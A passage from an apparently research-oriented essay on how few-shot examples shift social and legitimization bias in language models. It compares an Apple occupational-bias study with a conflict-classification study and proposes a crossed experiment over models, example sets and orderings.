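| E | −40 | −20 | −10 | −30 | +30 |
| F | −60 | −30 | −30 | −50 | +10 |
| Average size | 40 | 20 | 43 | 30 | 30 |
| Correlation with own bias | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | −0.63 |

The correlation alone doesn't show how much bias remains, because it stays at 1 whether a prompt halves every bias or pushes every occupation 30 points towards "male". Nor is the average size enough to tell which way the bias leans, because the two pushes against the stereotype produce the same average, although one keeps the original pattern and the other reverses it.

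The Apple results include cases of this. Prompting without examples cut Llama 3 70B's bias from 22.0 to 9.9 points, with a correlation of 0.94. In another test, the researchers replaced details in the question with neutral placeholders, then asked again with the original terms. This reduced Llama 3 8B's bias to 5.7 points, a fifth of its previous size, but the correlation was still 0.69. A user would call that a large success, although the researchers classify it as "moderate" transfer.

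The ambiguous sentences also account for most of the bias in the overall figures. With three examples, Llama 3 8B's bias was 45.9 points on ambiguous sentences and only 5.6 on unambiguous ones, so the bias persists largely where the sentence doesn't contain the answer. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) argues more generally that a model can have a social association that doesn't determine its answer, if the legitimate evidence is stronger. Most conflict notes contain such evidence, so a model's associations probably matter mainly in borderline events.

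Some of the study's other correlations mean even less, such as Llama 3 8B's transfer on questions about age. It was 0.98 or higher, but the researchers calculated it over just two groups, old and not old, with five seeds each. Any two distinct points have a correlation of 1 or −1, so high values here mostly show that the two groups stayed in the same order. Sivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that they show transfer only as correlation and make no causal claim.

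The Apple correlation is also calculated across 40 occupations within one model, while the conflict study compares four models using one number for each. Both results could be true of the same system. Examples might make a model more likely to answer "violence against civilians" for every event without changing which events are borderline. An Apple-style correlation over events would then be close to 1, but the legitimization bias difference could still jump by nine points.

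Other work has found that bias scores can change with the prompt while their order stays the same. *BiAxisBias* (2026) put the same question to eight models in five equivalent wordings. Bias scores varied across the wordings by 5 to 14 points, depending on the model, but the ranking of the models stayed mostly the same. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers politicians, countries and companies, reports that few-shot prompts slightly increased the size of the biases without changing their pattern. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) reports that randomised examples changed political bias scores and made them less variable, and that the last example had a particularly strong influence.

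The human rights study by Raad and colleagues also fits this, because its models kept their order and the narrower gap between them corresponds to a w of roughly two thirds. Only the conflict study doesn't fit, because the order of its models changed.

### Whether a sum of prior and evidence fits both studies

The Bayesian account of Bigelow and colleagues offers a possible compromise. In it, examples add evidence to a model's prior log odds, and the direction of the bias depends on whether the prior or the evidence from the prompt is larger.

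This describes the Apple results quite well. The last two columns of the invented table add a push against the stereotype to each occupation's prior. A weak push shrinks the biases and keeps their pattern, as the counter-stereotyped examples generally did. A strong push reverses the pattern, as the statements did in three models. The direction of the push also fits, since stereotyped examples left more bias than counter-stereotyped ones in all ten comparisons at equal counts, five in each series.

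The sum fits the growth of the effect less well. If each example adds evidence, the effect of stereotyped examples should keep increasing, though perhaps more slowly. In the first series, the bias rose to about 30 points with 40 examples and stayed there. In the second series, it stayed slightly below its level without examples. The sum also doesn't explain the lost accuracy.

The account does not easily explain why the models in the conflict study changed in opposite directions. If the same examples supplied the same evidence to every model, the dividing line between battles and attacks on civilians should have moved the same way in all of them.

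The theory doesn't require the evidence to be equal across models. In Bigelow and colleagues' account, the evidence is how much more probable the examples are under one reading of the task than under another, and each model learned its own readings in training. One model may treat a raid on a separatist hideout as a typical battle, and another may treat it as a borderline case. The sum can then fit all the conflict results, but only because it has a free parameter for every combination of model and prompt, so it no longer predicts any of them. It is also no longer consistent with the idea that the bias comes from the prompt, since the size and even the sign of the prompt's effect depend on the model.

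### An experiment that could decide the question

A decisive test needs many models and many sets of examples, with every model tested on every set. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' responses, describes how to analyse such a crossed design. It separates relative error, which changes the order of the things rated, from absolute error, which also includes shifts common to all the scores. A correlation detects only relative error, but a bias towards condemning is largely absolute error.

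For the conflict task, the experiment could look like this:

- **Models:** twelve, from several families and in several sizes. The tutorial recommends treating the models as a random sample if the conclusion is to cover language models in general.
- **Examples:** 20 random sets of five per category, from events outside the test set and including difficult ones. The first three per category form the smaller prompt.
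- **Order:** four arrangements of each set, including one that swaps battles and violence against civilians.
- **Baseline:** the same layout with the examples left out. Messing requires prompt variants to keep the task, the answer format and the scoring constant.
- **Events:** the 1,383 battles and attacks on civilians from Cameroon and Nigeria.

That makes 1,920 combinations of model and prompt, and about 2.7 million short classifications. This much computation is feasible for small models because a program can process each set of examples once and reuse the result for every event.

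The analysis would split each bias difference into parts:

Bias = overall average + model + example set + order + (model × example set) + remaining interactions and noise

It would also estimate w by comparing each model's bias with examples to its baseline. The competing accounts then predict different results:

| Account | Differences between models | Differences between example sets | Model × example set | w |
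| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The prompt replaces the bias | Small | Large | Small | Near 0 |
| The prompt adds to the bias | Large | Any size above zero | Small | Near 1 |
| Each model reads the examples in its own way | Any size | Any size | Large | No single value fits |

Twenty sets are enough to estimate the standard deviation between sets to within about a sixth of its value. Running the same design with up to 20 examples per category would also show whether w falls as the prompt grows, as it should if replacement is gradual.

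A noisy baseline would favour the strong reading, because it pulls the estimate of w towards zero and can make a persistent bias look as if the prompt had replaced it. To correct for this, the researchers could measure each baseline twice, on separate halves of the events, and see how well the two measurements agree. They could also try to estimate the model's contribution more directly. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (Cheng, Griffiths and Snell, 2026) works backwards from a model's answers on a bias test to the prior that would best explain them.

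A design of about this size is practical. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) gave each of 12 models 10 creativity prompts, 100 times each. The choice of prompt explained 36% of the variation in how original the responses were, and the choice of model explained 41%. For the number of ideas in a response, the figures were 4% and 51%. Because the prompt's share of the variation can depend on what is measured, the conflict version should analyse false accusations and false excuses separately, as well as the difference between them.

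Because the experiment records a result for every event, it would also yield the Apple measure. For each model, the researchers could calculate the correlation across all events between the log odds of "violence against civilians" with examples and without them, then compare it with the change in the model's bias. If the correlation were high but the bias varied between example sets, that would mean the model determines which events are borderline, while the direction in which it tends to err on them depends on the examples.
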